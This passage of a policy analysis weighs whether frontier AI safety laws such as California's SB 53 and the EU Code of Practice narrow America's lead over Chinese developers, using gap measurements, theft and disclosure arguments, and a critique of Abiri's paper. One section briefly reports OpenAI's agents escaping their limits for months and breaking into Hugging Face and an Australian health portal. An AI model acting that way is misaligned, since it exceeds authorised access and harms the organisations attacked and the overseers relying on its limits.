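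Chinese developers also mostly are not covered by the American rules. As written, SB 53 would apply to a Chinese company that offered a large enough model in California, but the models Epoch AI has estimated fall far below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. It estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4×10²⁴ operations and Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max with about 1.5×10²⁵. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be closer to the threshold.

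The argument is therefore right that frontier duties fall mainly on American companies, but that doesn't mean Chinese companies are freer overall. Chinese companies need their government's clearance before a public launch, which no American state requires, and they have worse access to chips. Nobody has compared how much time these burdens take.

### How large the gap is

The most useful measurements give the number of months between a Chinese model's release and the earlier release of the newest American model it can match. Epoch AI measures this with its capability index. CAISI runs its own tests, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro published in May (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag of open-weight (downloadable) models, the leading ones being Chinese.

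| Models | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight models, 2025 | AISI's cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests in four fields | About 6 months |
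| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's and AISI's cyber tests | About 4 months |

In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put America's lead on a popular chatbot ranking at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes a Stanford figure of 2.7% for March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it "the lowest on record", which can't be right if it used the same measure, because Stanford's February 2025 figure was lower.

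These percentages mean little even when they are accurate, because ratings on such a ranking have no natural zero. A model rated 1,400 leads one rated 1,362 by 2.8%. If the organizers added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would fall to 1.6%, but users would still prefer the higher-rated model in about 55% of comparisons.

The size of the measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, which committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, found a gap of eight months. On one well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI has never published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but not to one they haven't seen.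 *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, shows how quickly a headline can prove wrong. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* described the remaining gap as "a matter of weeks". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) later reported that, in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 may well have been only weeks behind on the coding and reasoning benchmarks in the news, but the cyber result matters more to an argument about security.

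CAISI's figures also need some caution. The agency belongs to an administration that wants America to win the AI race, and Representative Ro Khanna's letter (Khanna, 2026) cites public reports that CAISI was blocked from publishing some assessments. If officials held back results that showed a smaller gap, the published ones overstate America's lead. AISI's separate tests partly guard against this, and they show a somewhat smaller gap, though only in cyber tasks.

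### Why the gap changed

On several measures, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply seven months later, and SB 53 almost a year later, so neither can have caused the narrowing.

Biden's executive order fits the dates better. Sacks could cite its timing to support his claim, since it was in force from October 2023 to January 2025, almost exactly when Stanford's figure fell from 9.3% to 1.7%. But the order's reporting duty for models started at 10²⁶ operations, which no publicly released model had reached by July 2024, so the duty is unlikely to have slowed American developers that much. A likelier explanation for the fall is that DeepSeek worked out how to build a similar reasoning model within months of OpenAI introducing the first ones in September 2024.

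Since SB 53 took effect, estimates of the gap have ranged from about 4 to 9 months, depending on the model and the test. That is within the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI recorded before either law applied. When the gap can vary that much without any frontier rule, a three-week effect of one law won't be visible, so it is undetermined whether these laws have shrunk the gap.

Other causes are easier to document. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Ahmed lists export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) among the reasons China may fall further behind. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distillation using millions of exchanges, and that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through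 smuggling networks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyberattacks than expected from its other results.

Copying also reduces how much an American delay narrows the gap, because a Chinese developer can't copy a model that it can't yet use. If half of its progress depended on American releases, delaying those by three weeks would also set it back by about a week and a half. The gap would then shrink by only about a week and a half, instead of the three weeks that the argument assumes.

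### What a lead protects, and from whom

The case that a lead protects a country is strongest in cybersecurity. If a restricted American model can find a new kind of software flaw eight months before a downloadable model can, defenders have eight months to fix those flaws before criminals can find them too. A four-month lead halves that time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI has warned that defenders are getting less time. Strategists also argue that the strongest country can deter attacks, and that leading in AI brings advantages in intelligence and military planning that build on one another.

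But the lead helps only if the models do what their developers want. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, and the health portal of Australia, an American ally. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had been escaping their limits for months before the Hugging Face break-in. A larger lead over China would not have prevented the break-ins or the earlier escapes.

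These incidents don't prove that safety rules improve security, since SB 53 was already in force and didn't stop them. A supporter of safety rules who cites the incidents needs to name a duty that would have helped. One candidate is the monitoring duty that OpenAI asked California to add, but nobody has tested whether it would work.

Theft can also erase a lead. If Chinese spies copied an American developer's best model, the gap would close immediately, however fast American research was. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models and to do what they describe. If there is a 10% chance each year that theft wipes out a seven-month lead, a security rule that halves that chance saves an average of 0.35 months of lead a year, or about eleven days. By this measure, the rule would help if compliance delayed progress by three days a year, but would do more harm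 than good if it delayed progress by three weeks. Both sides argue about such rules without estimating how much of the lead they save or how much they delay progress.

American rules also can't do much about models developed elsewhere. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the government tests, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. Opponents of regulation are right that a law binding only American developers leaves this danger in place, but repealing the law would reduce the danger only if that gave defenders better tools sooner.

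### Whether disclosure helps adversaries

A separate claim is that adversaries would learn something useful from the documents these laws require. This claim doesn't depend on the laws slowing anyone down, and a reader can check much of it in the laws' text.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), code or training data. According to Gluck, the report on a new model must include its release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and summaries of risk assessments. A foreign intelligence agency could learn most of this by using the product. The risk assessments are more sensitive, since they might reveal that a model is good at something dangerous or that a safeguard is weak.

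| | What the developer may withhold from the public | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity or national security; must describe the redactions where possible | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks; must weigh security strongly before sharing incident reports |
| RAISE Act | Largely as SB 53 | As SB 53, but the state office has more discretion over sharing |
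| EU Code of Practice | May publish only a summary, with sensitive details removed | The full safety framework and model reports, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules |

The public documents carry little risk if developers redact them sensibly. Attackers would gain more from the files that officials hold. The EU's AI Office receives detailed reports from most of the leading developers, so one break-in there could expose several companies at once. This is a reason to ask how well these offices protect their computers, a question the laws' supporters rarely discuss.

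Apparently, no one has publicly reported a leak from documents filed under SB 53 or the EU Code. That is mildly reassuring, but the record is short, the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect, and a competent spy would keep a theft secret. The known losses came from companies, before any of these laws existed. In 2023, a hacker stole internal details about OpenAI's technology, and Meta's first Llama model leaked online.

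Anyone who claims that disclosure helps adversaries should be able to name a piece of information that the law requires developers to disclose, that they can't redact, and that an adversary couldn't get more easily elsewhere. I haven't seen an opponent of SB 53 do this.

### Assessing *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Abiri gives the fullest reply to the security argument. He argues that giving up regulation to win the AI race makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if racing ahead brings more security than danger. He rejects all three assumptions. Separating them is useful because readers can then ask anyone who invokes China which ones they have evidence for. But much of Abiri's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusions.

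To show that leads don't last, Abiri relies on the fall in America's lead in the chatbot ranking from 9.3% to 1.7%. But a small lead can still last. America's lead averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025, and Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier in that period was American.

The evidence that rules don't slow developers is mixed at best:

- Abiri introduces a survey of investors as early data on AI regulation, but the investors were asked about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.
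- IBM cut the time it spent clearing data for use by more than half, but it did so by adopting industry standards, not by obeying a law.
- British financial companies that completed a regulator's testing program attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The regulator chose which companies to admit, so they may have been more promising to begin with.
- The paper cites ERNIE Bot's six-month wait to show that China regulates strictly, then says that most leading Chinese models cleared the process "within weeks" to show that oversight needn't cause delays. Both can be true of different years, but then China's rules are a much smaller burden now than the first example suggests.

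Abiri concedes that badly designed rules cause harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act cost American banks more than $50 billion a year. He concludes that how a government regulates matters more than whether it regulates. This conclusion is more modest and easier to defend than the claim in the paper's abstract that all three promises of deregulation are false.

Some of the best replies are in work that Abiri cites. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has argued that advantages in AI compound, so the first leader may become impossible to catch. The past three years don't fit that pattern, since Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier. But the argument is about the future, and it could become true if AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since September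 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lead is worth about 8 points. If progress were three times as fast, the same lead would be worth about 25 points, and a developer delayed by a few weeks would lose three times as much capability as it would today.

Faster progress would also make mistakes more serious. A developer that released a dangerous model, or lost one to thieves, would give away three times as much. So both delays and mistakes matter more when progress is faster, and a legislator still has to ask how much a particular rule delays research and how much danger it prevents.
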